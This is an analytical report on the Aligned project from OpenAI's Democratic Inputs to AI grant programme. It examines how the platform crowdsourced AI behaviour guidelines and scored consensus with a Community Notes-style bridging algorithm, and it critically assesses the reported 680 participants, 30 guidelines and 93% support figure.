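# Findings of the Aligned project in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme

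## The OpenAI grant and the Aligned platform

Aligned was a web platform where members of the public proposed and rated guidelines, which were short written rules for how an AI model should behave on a particular topic. Energize AI, a start-up founded by the Harvard student Ethan Shaotran, built it in 2023 with a $100,000 grant from OpenAI. The team reported 680 participants in its initial tests. Thirty guidelines met the platform's criteria for consensus. The team called this set a constitution and reported 93% overall support for it.

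Every chatbot developer has to decide how its model should respond when users ask for medical advice, opinions about politicians or a picture of "a doctor". The law rules out some responses but leaves many open, and in practice the developer's staff choose among those when they train the model. OpenAI's call for grant proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), was published on 25 May 2023 and started from the position that no single person, company or country should dictate such choices.

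### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's nonprofit organisation offered ten grants of $100,000 each for trial democratic processes to decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the bounds of the law. OpenAI defined a "democratic process" as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and decide on an outcome by a transparent method. It left the details to applicants. The right group might vary with the question. A rule that affects a minority could call for more members of that minority, and a rule about children could call for teachers and psychologists. Deliberation meant discussion in which people come to understand each other's views and reconsider their own. OpenAI mentioned elected representatives, majority voting and random juries, among other methods, as ways to make the decision.

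Applicants could pick from eight policy questions or write their own. One was under what conditions, if any, AI assistants should give medical, financial or legal advice. Another was whether assistants should stay neutral, refuse or provide sources when asked about the viewpoints of public figures. A third was how varied the people in generated images should be when the prompt is vague, such as "a CEO". OpenAI steered applicants toward questions that needed more than a yes or no answer. It also limited the programme to model behaviour so that it could test a recommendation by comparing a model that followed it with one that did not.

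The grant terms required each team to build a prototype, engage at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October 2023 and release its code under an open-source licence. OpenAI planned to notify the winners on 14 July, so a team that started that day had fourteen weeks. Aligned had 680 participants, which exceeded the minimum by 180. Its tests were designed as a pilot.

OpenAI said it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions, at least for the time being, and that it cared more about better methods than about the particular answers they produced. It called the programme a complement to government regulation, not a replacement. It also warned applicants about common problems with public consultation, including manipulation by special interests, poorly informed participants and "participation washing" (consulting people for show).

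Some of the qualities OpenAI wanted in a proposal are in tension. It asked for measures against trolls and fake accounts, for smaller groups to have a chance to influence matters that concern them, and for processes that could scale up online. It conceded that a virtual process might lose some of the benefits of talking in person. Aligned accepted that trade-off almost entirely.

### Selecting the ten teams

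Nearly 1,000 applications arrived from 113 countries, and about one in a hundred succeeded. According to OpenAI's later summary of the programme, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a joint committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the teams. Far more than ten teams were qualified, and the committee selected for a spread of backgrounds and approaches. Selection therefore means that the committee found a proposal sound and usefully different from the others, not necessarily that it ranked the proposal among the ten best.

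The teams had members from 12 countries, with expertise in fields including law, journalism, peace-building and machine learning. Their approaches differed widely, as shown by the one-line project descriptions in OpenAI's public code repository (OpenAI, 2023). Deliberation at Scale put people into small, AI-facilitated video calls. Democratic Fine-Tuning used a chatbot to draw out participants' values, then linked those values into a graph that developers could use to train a model. Generative Social Choice used mathematics to condense many free-text opinions into a short list of statements, with a guarantee of fair representation.

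According to its entry, Aligned would develop guidelines through "live, large-scale participation and a 'community notes' algorithm". Community Notes is the system on X, formerly Twitter, through which users add context to posts. It favours notes that people who usually disagree find helpful. OpenAI had named it in the original call as one of the projects that inspired the programme.

OpenAI gave the teams hands-on support while they built and encouraged them to document their work in two standard formats, "process cards" and "run reports". Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to the programme who had devised the cards, explained them at the teams' Demo Day, a day of presentations at OpenAI in September 2023. In the transcript on the event's web page, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), he compares them to the standard descriptions that developers publish for machine-learning models. A card sets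 out a process's inputs, outputs, side effects and evaluation criteria, while a run report covers what happened in a particular pilot. With both documents, an AI company could judge where a process might fit into its own decisions, and one team could swap in a part that another had built.

### Energize AI and its paper

The project's paper lists four authors: Ethan Shaotran, Ido Pesok, Sam Jones and Emi Liu. OpenAI's repository names only the first three as the team. The Demo Day page lists Shaotran with Energize AI and Harvard, Pesok as a junior developer at Amazon, and Jones as a chief technology officer and researcher with several Harvard affiliations. The group was small and mostly technical compared with teams such as Collective Dialogues, which included a professor of peace studies and a consultant to the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe.

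Public input to AI does not seem to have been Energize.AI's main business. The Almanac, a local newspaper in California, describes the company as a provider of scheduling assistance. The newspaper was covering Shaotran because *WIRED* had identified the Harvard student as one of the engineers working with Elon Musk to gain access to US federal government systems. The same news prompted The Daily Dot to look back at the grant, which it dated to January 2024. OpenAI awarded the grant in 2023, before the team built and tested the platform, and published its summary of the programme in January 2024.

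Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) begin their case for the platform in *Aligned* by arguing that the major AI companies had tried to gather outside input on alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people want), but often "behind closed doors". They proposed a process that anyone could watch and join. Their complaint has some force, since a company that consults people privately can also decide privately which of their views to keep. The qualifier "often" matters, though, because at least one large developer was already moving toward more open consultation. OpenAI's call of May 2023 had announced a partnership on public input with the Collective Intelligence Project, including a contribution to that group's forthcoming "Alignment Assemblies".

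In an eleven-page paper, Shaotran and colleagues present Aligned as a platform for the global governance of frontier models (the most capable AI systems of the day) and eventually of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They invite other AI companies to "plug and play" into it.

### What a participant did

In its Demo Day presentation, the team apparently raised the obvious alternative to building a platform, a shared Google document in which everybody writes down the rules they want. According to an attendee's notes, *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), the input gets too messy. A shared document gives no way to tell a rule that most readers accept from one that a single determined person keeps typing back in. Aligned split the job into small, separate actions whose results a computer could add up.

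A participant could begin by proposing a guideline, and an AI then refined the wording, partly to avoid partisan language. In a hypothetical example, a participant writes that chatbots giving medical advice should "stop the nanny-state disclaimers and just answer the question". The AI might turn this into a rule that an assistant should give direct medical information and keep its warnings brief. The proposal is much the same, but a reader who dislikes the phrase "nanny state" no longer has that reason to reject it.

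That matters a good deal on a platform designed to find agreement between people who usually disagree. If a rule's wording suggests its author's political side, raters may respond to that and ignore the content. The rewriting also has a drawback. Other participants judge the AI's version of a proposal, and a small change of wording can alter what a rule permits. In the invented example, the author never offered the concession that warnings be "brief". The attendee's notes on Aligned include a similar question about whether a different AI model would have led to substantially different principles. Underneath, the note-taker wrote only "fully open / open source", with no speaker's name. Open code lets outsiders see how the process works, but answering the question would require running the process again with another model and comparing the results.

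Participants also rated guidelines. In the team's code, Energize AI's *Aggregation Module* (2023), a rating of "helpful" counted as support and any other rating as a lack of support. If a participant had not rated a guideline, the program recorded a blank, so participants did not have to rate every guideline for their views to count.

In the last step, the code downloads the latest topics, guidelines, ratings and user records from the platform, scores the guidelines with a method adapted from Community Notes, and sends the accepted ones back to the platform as the current public constitution. Running the code again after more ratings had come in could produce a different list, which is presumably what OpenAI meant by "live" participation. The attendee's notes describe the constitution as human-readable and machine-readable, meaning that people could read the rules on a web page and a developer's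 software could load them directly.

There is little evidence of discussion in the Aligned process. OpenAI had defined a democratic process partly by deliberation, in which people hear one another's reasons and reconsider. The steps in the attendee's notes are proposing, refining and then finding consensus by algorithm, and the data that Energize AI exported for scoring held no comments or replies. Participants could learn from one another's guidelines what other people wanted, but they would have needed some other way to learn why or to reply. In this respect Aligned was closer to an ongoing opinion poll whose respondents also write the questions than to a citizens' assembly, where members meet and argue before they vote.

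### The design principles and the "constitutional committee"

The attendee wrote down three principles for the platform: simple, scalable and transparent. The attendee didn't define them, but the platform's design gives a fair idea of what each one covered.

Aligned was simple to use because its tasks were small. Writing a rule, or marking someone else's as helpful, takes little time and no training. This simplicity helped the process scale, as did using software for work that a facilitator would do in a meeting. An AI tidied the proposals and an algorithm identified points of agreement, so many more people could have taken part without a matching increase in moderators. OpenAI had asked for a scalable process. That is also the most likely reason Aligned left out discussion, which is the hardest part of a democratic process to run with large numbers of people.

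The team sought to avoid closed-door decision-making by working transparently. Anyone could read the constitution, and the code that produced it is public. But the published code leaves a blank for a private key to Energize AI's data, so outsiders can check the method but need the company's cooperation to repeat it on the real ratings.

Shaotran and colleagues call their approach "a constitutional committee framework". The name seems to refer to the bodies that draft national constitutions, and the paper mentions the United States Constitution, as The Daily Dot reported. On this reading, the public takes the place of the drafting committee and produces written rules that take precedence over an AI company's everyday choices.

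The analogy is loose in at least two ways. A drafting committee usually has a fixed membership that debates a text and adopts it as a whole, whereas Aligned's participants rated guidelines one at a time and the algorithm assembled those that passed. A national constitution also binds the government, but Aligned's was not binding on anyone, since OpenAI had said from the start that the experiments would not determine its decisions.

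### From Demo Day to OpenAI's summary

The team presented Aligned at the September Demo Day to the other grant recipients, OpenAI staff, and researchers from universities and other AI companies. A time stamp in the scoring code shows that part of it was run on 25 September, and the finished file is dated 13 October, a week before the public reports were due. The paper followed on 15 November. OpenAI posted its recording of Demo Day on 29 November.

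On 16 January 2024 OpenAI published its summary of all ten projects and announced a new "Collective Alignment" team, which would build a system for collecting public input and feeding it into the company's models. In 2025 OpenAI reported that, as part of this work, it had gathered views from more than 1,000 people around the world and used some of those views to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

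## How Aligned decided that a guideline had consensus

The simplest way to choose guidelines from ratings is to count the ratings and set a pass mark. Twitter began that way in 2021 with Birdwatch, the pilot that became Community Notes, where a note qualified if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A large group of like-minded people could therefore get a note approved without anyone else's agreement, and researchers warned that organised groups could exploit the rule. The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes its replacement, a bridging algorithm, so called because it looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Aligned's version of the algorithm also kept a pass mark.

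A bridging algorithm needs some way to tell who usually disagrees with whom. In the interview *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues), members of the Community Notes team explain that their algorithm relies entirely on rating histories. It picks out notes that people agree on after disagreeing about earlier ones, and nobody has to state a political position.

### How the model explains a rating

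The notebook that Energize AI published (a file holding code together with its output) arranges the ratings in a grid, with a row for each participant and a column for each guideline. A "helpful" rating is a 1, any other rating is a 0, and the calculation skips blank cells. The model then predicts every rating from four parts:

predicted rating = mu + user intercept + guideline intercept + (user factor × guideline factor)

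Mu is a single baseline for the whole platform that reflects how readily participants rate guidelines as helpful. The user intercept adjusts for how generously each person rates. Someone who likes almost everything has a high user intercept, so their approval is weaker evidence about any particular guideline.

The two factors represent shared leanings. Each participant and each guideline has a positive or negative position on a line. The product of the two positions raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. If people who want blunt medical advice from chatbots also tend to want political opinions from them, the model will place those people and those guidelines on the same side. Aligned used one line, so the model could represent only one main division among its participants.

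The guideline intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for the baseline, the raters' generosity and their shared leanings. Aligned used this number to measure agreement between raters with different leanings.

### The three tests for entry

With the notebook's default settings, a guideline entered the constitution if it met all three of these conditions:

- Its intercept was above 0.375.
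- It had at least 5 ratings.
- Its raw support, the share of its raters who marked it "helpful", was at least 80%.

An invented example shows why the intercept test matters. Suppose 100 people rate two guidelines. Eighty have a factor of +0.5 and twenty have a factor of −0.5. Mu is 0.4 and every user intercept is 0. With the values in the table, the predictions equal each group's average rating.

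| Guideline | "Helpful" ratings from the 80 | "Helpful" ratings from the 20 | Raw support | Factor | Intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly liked | 64 | 16 | 80% | 0 | 0.4 | Passes |
| One-sided | 80 | 0 | 80% | 1 | 0.1 | Fails |

Both groups give the broadly liked guideline an average rating of 0.8. Because their ratings are the same, the factor is 0 and the intercept covers the full distance from the baseline (0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8). For the one-sided guideline, the prediction has to be 1 in the large group and 0 in the small one. A factor of 1 and an intercept of 0.1 achieve this, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. The intercepts are therefore 0.4 and 0.1, although a simple count would have scored the two guidelines equally.

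### Why the penalties differ

The real program's results do not match the averages exactly, because it also penalizes large values. For each rating, it adds a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept (and of mu) and 0.03 times the absolute size of each factor. It then searches for the values that minimize the total of prediction errors and penalties. Where an intercept and a factor would explain the ratings equally well, the factor usually adds a smaller penalty.

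Even with equal penalties, the factor would have accounted for most of the pattern in the one-sided example, since no single intercept can produce a 1 for one group and a 0 for the other. The unequal penalties matter more when either the intercept or the factor could explain the ratings. Suppose that only the group of eighty has rated a guideline, and all of them like it. Either an intercept of 0.6 or a factor of 1.2 would explain this. With Aligned's penalties and the other values held fixed, the best fit is an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of about 0.74, so the guideline fails. If both penalties had a weight of 0.15, the best fit would be an intercept of about 0.52 and a factor of 0, and the guideline would pass. Under Aligned's settings, approval from one side therefore counts as mostly partisan until people on the other side approve too.

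The penalties also make the intercept test stricter than it appears in the table. With mu still at 0.4, the penalty would shrink the broadly liked guideline's intercept from 0.4 to about 0.35, which is just too low. To pass, the guideline would need about 83% approval in both groups. The required approval also depends on the baseline, because a guideline has less room to stand out on a platform where people like nearly everything.

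### The consensus score

For each guideline that passed, the program calculated a consensus score from its raw support, r, and its intercept, i:

consensus score = (1.1 − r) × i + r − 0.1

In effect, the formula subtracts 0.10 from the raw support, then adds the remaining gap to 1 multiplied by the intercept. A guideline with raw support of 0.93 and an intercept of 0.45 therefore scores 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.45, or about 0.91. The notebook contains no explanation for subtracting 0.10.

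Raw support affects the score much more than the intercept does. In the same example, raising the intercept by 0.1 would add less than 0.02 to the score. Bridging mainly affects which guidelines are included, and their scores then depend mostly on raw support. A score of 0.91 does not mean that 91% of people agreed with the guideline.

### Five ratings are too few

Four "helpful" ratings out of five are enough to pass both the count test and the support test. If the five raters were a random sample of a wider public, the 95% Wilson interval (a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion) would run from about 38% to 96%, which includes both nearly universal support and support from only a minority. With five out of five, the interval still reaches down to 57%. With forty out of fifty, it narrows to between 67% and 89%.

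Anyone can propose a guideline on the platform, so when there are many proposals, some can pass both tests by luck. A guideline that exactly half the public likes has about a 19% chance of getting at least four "helpful" ratings from five random raters, which is enough to pass.

The intercept test offers less protection against sparse data than one might expect. In the notebook, a guideline's penalty grows in proportion to its number of ratings, so the program shrinks an intercept based on five ratings by the same proportion as one based on five hundred. Some other statistical models shrink estimates more when they have less data.

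The program's method of searching for the best values makes this problem worse. It gives a new guideline a random starting intercept between 0 and 1, then adjusts it in steps whose size depends on the guideline's share of all the ratings on the platform. The run saved in the notebook stopped after 100 steps, the minimum the code allows. If a new guideline had 5 of the platform's 5,000 ratings, 100 steps would close only about 2% of the gap between its starting intercept and its best-fitting value. Since five out of eight random starts are above 0.375, such a guideline could pass or fail the intercept test largely by chance in its first run. Later runs start from the saved values, so they would reduce the error.

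Careless ratings also distort results more in a small sample. When a guideline has five ratings, one careless rating moves its raw support by twenty percentage points. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the Community Notes model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. Aligned's version likewise has no measure of how careful a rater is.

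How much this matters depends on how many ratings the accepted guidelines received, and the notebook does not print those counts. A guideline with a hundred ratings would have much stronger evidence of consensus than one with only the minimum number.

### What counts as a group

The groups in Aligned's model are patterns in the ratings. An optional last step in the notebook collects demographic data from Prolific, a service that recruits people for paid studies, but it runs after the scoring and does not affect it. A high intercept is therefore evidence of agreement across the main split in how participants rated guidelines, but does not establish agreement between men and women, between conservatives and liberals, or between people in different countries.

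OpenAI described Energize AI's process as one of three in the programme designed to find proposals with strong support across polarised groups. As an example of the results, it cited another team, Collective Dialogues, whose guidelines all had more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans in the United States. Reporting support by party is a more direct test of agreement across groups, because readers can see which groups agreed and by how much. Energize AI could have made a similar comparison by combining its ratings with the Prolific data.

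Using a single line also leaves some minorities unprotected. In the worked example, twenty people disliked the broadly liked guideline, sixteen from the large group and four from the small one. All twenty might object for the same reason, for example because they are blind or belong to the same religion. Because they are spread evenly across the main divide, the guideline's factor stays at 0 and it still passes. OpenAI's call had suggested bringing in more of the people a rule affects, but the algorithm cannot do this.

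### What happened to divisive notes on X

Community Notes has run for much longer than Aligned did and on a far larger scale, so its record is the best available evidence of how this kind of algorithm handles contested subjects. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026, *Science Advances*) examined 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. The line that the model infers from ratings closely followed the main political divide in all 13 countries compared. In some, such as Japan and Brazil, that divide combined left-right position with attitudes toward elites.

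The model was therefore detecting real disagreement, but it also kept most notes from appearing. Only about 12% of the notes that flagged a post as misleading reached "Helpful" status, which makes a note visible to everyone. Raters agreed that about 3% were unhelpful, and the other 85% stayed unresolved. Election notes reached "Helpful" status less often than notes overall in each of the four campaigns that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied. In the 2024 US presidential election, the rate was 6.9% for election notes and 14.7% for all notes from the same period. The gaps were smaller in Britain (8.2% against 10.9%), France (12.8% against 16.8%) and Germany (8.6% against 11.9%). Notes about scams and impersonation, which rarely split people along party lines, reached "Helpful" status 39% of the time.

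These figures do not prove that the missing election notes deserved to appear, since some may have been inaccurate or badly written. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided that uncertainty by using simulated data, where they knew which notes were helpful. The algorithm suppressed a substantial share of the helpful notes, although this result depends on how realistic the simulated raters were. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a real case involving a false rumour that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Users wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared.

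Baxter and colleagues acknowledge that no note appears when opposing raters cannot agree on one. They consider this less of a problem, because a note that one side considers unfair may inform few people and could reduce trust in the whole system. They also argue that polarisation can raise the quality of the notes that are published, because people who distrust each other tend to agree only on very accurate ones.

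The basic trade-off applies to Aligned because it uses the same formula. When approval of a guideline follows the main divide, the guideline's intercept falls, however good it may be. Aligned's 80% test makes it harder still for a guideline to pass if more than a fifth of raters reject it. A constitution built this way will tend to have gaps on the questions where people disagree most, which are often those on which a developer most wants public guidance. The algorithm can still accept a guideline on a divisive topic if its wording suits both sides, but such wording may leave the hardest part of the question unanswered.

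The percentages from X do not apply to Aligned. Aligned's 680 participants were rating rules for AI, and the main split among them need not have been political. X also has incentives that Aligned's scoring code lacks. Contributors earn the right to write notes through "Rating Impact", which rewards them when their ratings match a note's eventual status. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), after X introduced this system, notes on controversial content were less likely than other notes to reach "Helpful" status. Some of the shortfall on X may therefore come from raters avoiding risky judgements rather than from the bridging formula.

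Aligned's guidelines also can't be defended on grounds of accuracy, as Community Notes can. Researchers can compare a note with the facts or with the work of professional fact-checkers. Wojcik and colleagues also surveyed people with different political views, who considered the notes selected by their algorithm helpful. Fact-checkers can't determine whether a chatbot should give its opinion of a politician. Agreement is itself the goal for a guideline, so the case for Aligned's results depends heavily on who took part and how many of them rated each guideline.

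### The settings behind the published constitution

The notebook does not show whether the published constitution came from these exact settings. The saved run used the default thresholds and sent its results to the live platform, which returned a success message. But the output does not list the accepted guidelines, and Energize AI could have changed the thresholds or run the program again before the paper came out. The notebook also does not include a calculation of the 93% overall support that Shaotran and colleagues report for their 30 guidelines.

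## The guidelines that passed and the support they received

Shaotran and colleagues report 93% "overall support" for the constitution but do not define that figure in their abstract. Several quite different calculations could produce it.

### Who took part

At least some participants probably came through Prolific, the paid survey site, since Energize AI wrote code to collect Prolific's demographic data and would have had little reason to do so without running studies there. Others may have joined by invitation, since the attendee's notes, *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day*, include the words "invited guest" under a question about how to "get the number". The saved notebook contains no output from the Prolific step, so it has no breakdown by age, country or politics.

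The online encyclopedia IQ.wiki gives a slightly higher number of participants. According to its article on Shaotran, the founder announced on 16 January 2024, the day OpenAI published its summary of the programme, that Aligned had reached 93% consensus in a study of "700 global users". The most likely explanation is that someone rounded 680 up, although a few more people could have joined after the paper came out in November. The article also gives the wrong year for the grant, so it is weak evidence of a second, larger test. "Global" suggests participants from several countries, but the article does not name any.

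The number of ratings matters more than the number of participants, and under the program's default settings it could be anywhere from 150 to 20,400. The minimum is 150 because each of the 30 guidelines needed at least five ratings. The maximum is 20,400 because each of the 680 participants could rate each guideline only once. If there were only 150 ratings, at least 530 participants would have rated none of the guidelines in the constitution.

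### What 93% could measure

The table lists four possible meanings. The minimum values assume that the team used the notebook's default entry tests.

| Possible meaning of "overall support" | Lowest possible value | What 93% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average raw support, with each guideline counting equally | 80% | On average, 93% of a guideline's raters marked it "helpful" |
| "Helpful" ratings as a share of all ratings of the 30 guidelines | 80% | Much the same, but guidelines with more ratings count for more |
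| Average consensus score | Just over 81% | Average raw support was higher still, probably 96% to 98% |
| Share of people who endorsed the constitution as a whole | 0% | 93% of the people asked accepted the full set |

The 0.93 figure is most likely an average of raw support. The program already calculates raw support for each guideline, and every rating it handles is for a single guideline. If the team also asked people to vote on the whole constitution, it did so outside this program. The figure could also be based on the consensus score, but that would require nearly unanimous approval. With an intercept of 0.45, for example, a guideline needs raw support of about 97% to score 0.93.

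If the figure is an average of raw support, the team's selection rule kept it from falling below 80%. Suppose participants proposed 300 guidelines, and 30 passed with 93% support while the other 270 failed with an average of 50%. Average support across all the proposals would be about 54%, but the constitution's would still be 93%. The figure therefore describes the guidelines the platform selected, not how far the participants, let alone the wider public, agreed about AI.

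93% is fairly high within the range that the rule allows. At most about a third of the guidelines could have been right at the 80% mark, and only if every rater had approved all the others. So most of the guidelines in the constitution did more than barely pass.

Luck could have raised the average, because a guideline that happens to get favourable raters is more likely to pass. This effect is larger when each guideline has fewer ratings. If the true level of support for proposals is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and raters are a random sample of the public, an observed average of 93% would correspond to true support of about 81% with five ratings per accepted guideline, and about 91% with fifty. The real proposals may have been better or worse than this assumes, but readers still need the rating counts to judge the 93% figure.

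### Agreement on contested topics

Neither the abstract nor the notebook includes the text of any guideline, which makes the support figures hard to interpret. Aligned's participants may have agreed on what a model should do about a contested topic, or only on a general way of answering, such as presenting several views.

OpenAI reported that a clause from another team, Collective Dialogues, called for a policy to be "expanded on and updated regularly" as new issues arose and AI improved. On average, 85% of participants supported it. People with opposite views on what a chatbot may say could all accept the clause, because it concerns how to maintain a policy and leaves its content open.

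The Collective Dialogues guidelines with over 72% support in each US political group included some on vaccine information, which OpenAI singled out as a known divisive issue. That support may be a stronger result than Aligned's 93% if Aligned's guidelines dealt mostly with easier questions.

A list of accepted guidelines also leaves out disagreements. *Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes that the public help write rules for national AI models, recommends marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreement stays on the record. Aligned's constitution had no place for contested guidelines. It would omit a proposal that split the participants evenly, as well as one that nearly everyone disliked or one that only three people had rated.

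Energize AI's program calculates a factor and an intercept for every rated guideline, including those that fail, and sends them all back to the platform. Energize AI therefore had much of the information it needed to add a second list, of guidelines with low intercepts and factors far from zero. That list would have shown an AI developer where the public had no common answer.

### Approving each guideline and approving the set

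Even if 93% of people support each guideline, far fewer may support all of them. If everyone rated all 30 guidelines and each had exactly 93% support, the share approving the entire list would depend on how the objections were distributed. If the same 7% of people rejected every guideline, 93% would approve the entire list. If each person's objections were independent of one another, only about 11% would (0.93^30). If the objections were spread as evenly as possible across people, nobody would, because there would be enough for everyone to reject two guidelines.

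People can accept a constitution without liking every rule in it, just as most citizens probably accept their legal system despite disliking some of its laws. Someone who likes all 30 guidelines may still reject the set because it leaves out something important or because two of its rules conflict. For example, raters might favour both a rule that a chatbot should answer medical questions directly and a rule that it should send people with symptoms to a doctor. A developer who adopted both would still need to know which takes priority, and this cannot be determined from ratings of the separate rules.

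According to the attendee's notes, someone at Demo Day asked how the team would answer a member of the public who complained, "I did not vote for these principles!" Even an active Aligned participant could have made that complaint, because the program built the constitution from ratings of individual guidelines.

Researchers can ask people about a constitution as a whole. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared two constitutions that AI models helped generate from human input. In the older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, a model guesses the principles behind people's choices between two chatbot responses. The new method, Grounded Constitutional AI, also uses people's written reasons for their choices and general statements of the values they want AI to follow. A model rewrites this material as candidate principles, and the program groups similar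 ones, summarises each group and keeps those with the highest scores.

Survey participants preferred the constitution from the new method, for themselves and for widespread use in governing AI. They also considered it more coherent, more pluralistic and better grounded morally. Coherence and pluralism depend on how principles fit together and what range of views they cover, so an average of separate approval ratings cannot measure either. A "helpful" rating on Aligned also does not distinguish between personal and general use, though a person may want blunt answers from their own chatbot but prefer a more cautious rule for everyone.

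Bell and colleagues also give an example of how a preference can mislead when nobody records the reason for it. A user had typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both chatbot responses politely asked what this meant. An annotator preferred the longer response because of its tone, describing the shorter one in a written explanation as "a little snarky". Without that explanation, the obvious guess would have been that the annotator wanted more detail. Aligned's program likewise received approvals without reasons. Two people could have marked the same guideline "helpful" while expecting it to lead to different behaviour, and their disagreement would appear only when a developer applied it to a real conversation.

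Aligned's participants might still well have endorsed their constitution by a large majority. To find out, the team would have needed to show people the finished list and ask whether they accepted it, ideally alongside an alternative.

### Scaling, confidence and enjoyment

Shaotran and colleagues also state in the abstract that the platform "naturally scales" and gave the community confidence and enjoyment. They give no figures for these claims there.

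In the notebook's saved run, Energize AI's program completed its 100 steps in about nine seconds on a machine without a graphics processor, so scoring a pilot of this size took little computation. A much larger platform would have needed changes to the code, because the program builds a complete grid of participants and guidelines, including the blank cells. With a million participants and 10,000 guidelines, the grid would have ten billion cells, and one copy would take up about 40 gigabytes at four bytes per cell.

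Adding participants would also make the program's estimates less accurate unless it ran for longer, because each participant would account for a smaller share of the ratings. With ten times as many participants, each rating the same number of guidelines as before, a new participant's values would move only about a tenth as far from their random starting points in 100 steps. Both problems have ordinary engineering solutions. Community Notes uses the same basic formula with many millions of ratings, so the method can work at a large scale.

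Getting enough ratings for each guideline is harder, because new participants propose guidelines as well as rate them. If everyone rates 20 guidelines and one person in ten proposes one, each guideline gets an average of 200 ratings, whether the platform has 680 participants or 680,000. More participants would improve the evidence for each guideline only if people rated more guidelines, proposed fewer or concentrated on the most promising proposals. The larger platform would have a thousand times as many guidelines to sort through, and a much longer constitution if the same proportion passed.

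OpenAI did not specify what Aligned's participants had confidence in. It could have been the platform, the guidelines or the public's ability to govern AI, and high confidence in one would not imply high confidence in the others. OpenAI was more specific about two other teams, Collective Dialogues and Deliberation at Scale, which found that taking part in a deliberation session made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI behaviour. That finding concerns a change in belief after discussion, whereas most of Aligned's process involved no discussion.

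Enjoyment is easier to interpret, and it matters because the platform depends on people coming back to rate new guidelines. But Prolific pays people to complete studies. If much of Aligned's feedback came from Prolific recruits, that feedback would show only that they found the task pleasant as paid work. The team could have found out whether people would return without payment by counting how many did.

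## Reported limitations and OpenAI's account of the results

Shaotran and colleagues mention no limitations in the abstract of their paper. They call their tests "initial", which implies that more should follow, but they do not say which results might change. Abstracts rarely have room for caveats, so the omission is weak evidence of how confident the team was.

### Questions at Demo Day

The team may have acknowledged a weakness in an answer at the September 2023 Demo Day. The speaker said the project had tried to include users with different ideologies, cultures and incomes, called this "an ongoing effort", and invited anyone interested to join the platform. OpenAI's transcript does not name the speaker and omits Aligned's talk. However, the answer comes between the talks by Collective Dialogues and Democratic Fine-Tuning, where Aligned spoke according to the attendee's notes, and the mention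 of "our platform" would fit Aligned. The attribution is still a guess, since the speaker could have belonged to another team.

If the answer was Aligned's, an open invitation was a weak remedy, because it mostly attracts people who already know about a project and care about its subject. It can therefore add users without adding much variety. To fill the gaps, the team would have needed to identify and recruit the missing groups.

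In *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day*, an attendee wondered whether Aligned adjusted for minorities and culturally disadvantaged groups or simply went by numbers. The bridging algorithm doesn't go only by numbers, but it gives no extra weight to any named group.

The attendee also asked whether the process could fit different contexts. Energize AI's program downloads the platform's topics but does not use them in scoring, and it produces one list of guidelines for everyone. If most participants in one country wanted a guideline and most participants elsewhere rejected it, the guideline would fail everywhere, including in that country.

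At the same event, the Collective Dialogues presenter was more forthcoming about that project's results, reporting fairly even support across segments of the US population but saying it was unclear whether the process had bridged a divide or the team had just picked an uncontentious issue. The team planned to try the most contentious issues next, and OpenAI later reported that the project had found strong support on vaccine information. Aligned's 93% overall support could also reflect uncontentious issues rather than bridged divides.

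### What OpenAI credited to Aligned

In its summary of 16 January 2024, OpenAI gave each team a short panel and used the main text for lessons from the whole programme. OpenAI names Energize.AI once in the main text, as one of three teams, with Collective Dialogues and Recursive Public, that aimed to find proposals with strong support across polarised groups. The summary's next sentence gives a 72% figure that applies only to Collective Dialogues, although it is easy to read as applying to all three.

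OpenAI's main text does not mention Aligned's 680 participants, 30 guidelines or 93% figure. It gives support figures for only one team, so the omission does not imply a negative judgement of Aligned. The one-line entry for Aligned in OpenAI's code repository describes the method but gives no results.

### Lessons from the ten projects

OpenAI attributes most of its lessons to "some", "many" or "most" teams and does not link any of the following lessons to Aligned. They are therefore reasons to check Aligned's results for these problems, but they do not establish whether the problems occurred there.

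Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to capture deeper values that change slowly, and sensitive or frequent enough to detect shifts in views. Aligned could update its constitution whenever new ratings arrived, which is an advantage over a single survey. But its program does not take the date of a rating into account, so an opinion from the first day counts as much as one from the last. A participant's change of mind has no effect unless they return to revise the rating.

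This matters more for guidelines close to the pass mark. If eight of ten raters mark a guideline "helpful" and one of them changes their mind, its support falls from 80% to 70% and it drops out of the constitution. A guideline with 93 supporters among 100 raters could lose 13 of them and still pass the support test.

Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave. A hypothetical example shows how this could affect Aligned's results. Suppose 90% of optimists and 60% of everyone else support a rule that lets chatbots give direct medical advice. If optimists make up half the public, 75% of the public supports the rule. If they make up four-fifths of the sample, 84% of the sample supports it, enough to pass the 80% test. The same bias would lower support for a rule that restricts chatbots, so it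 could have changed which guidelines passed without raising Aligned's average.

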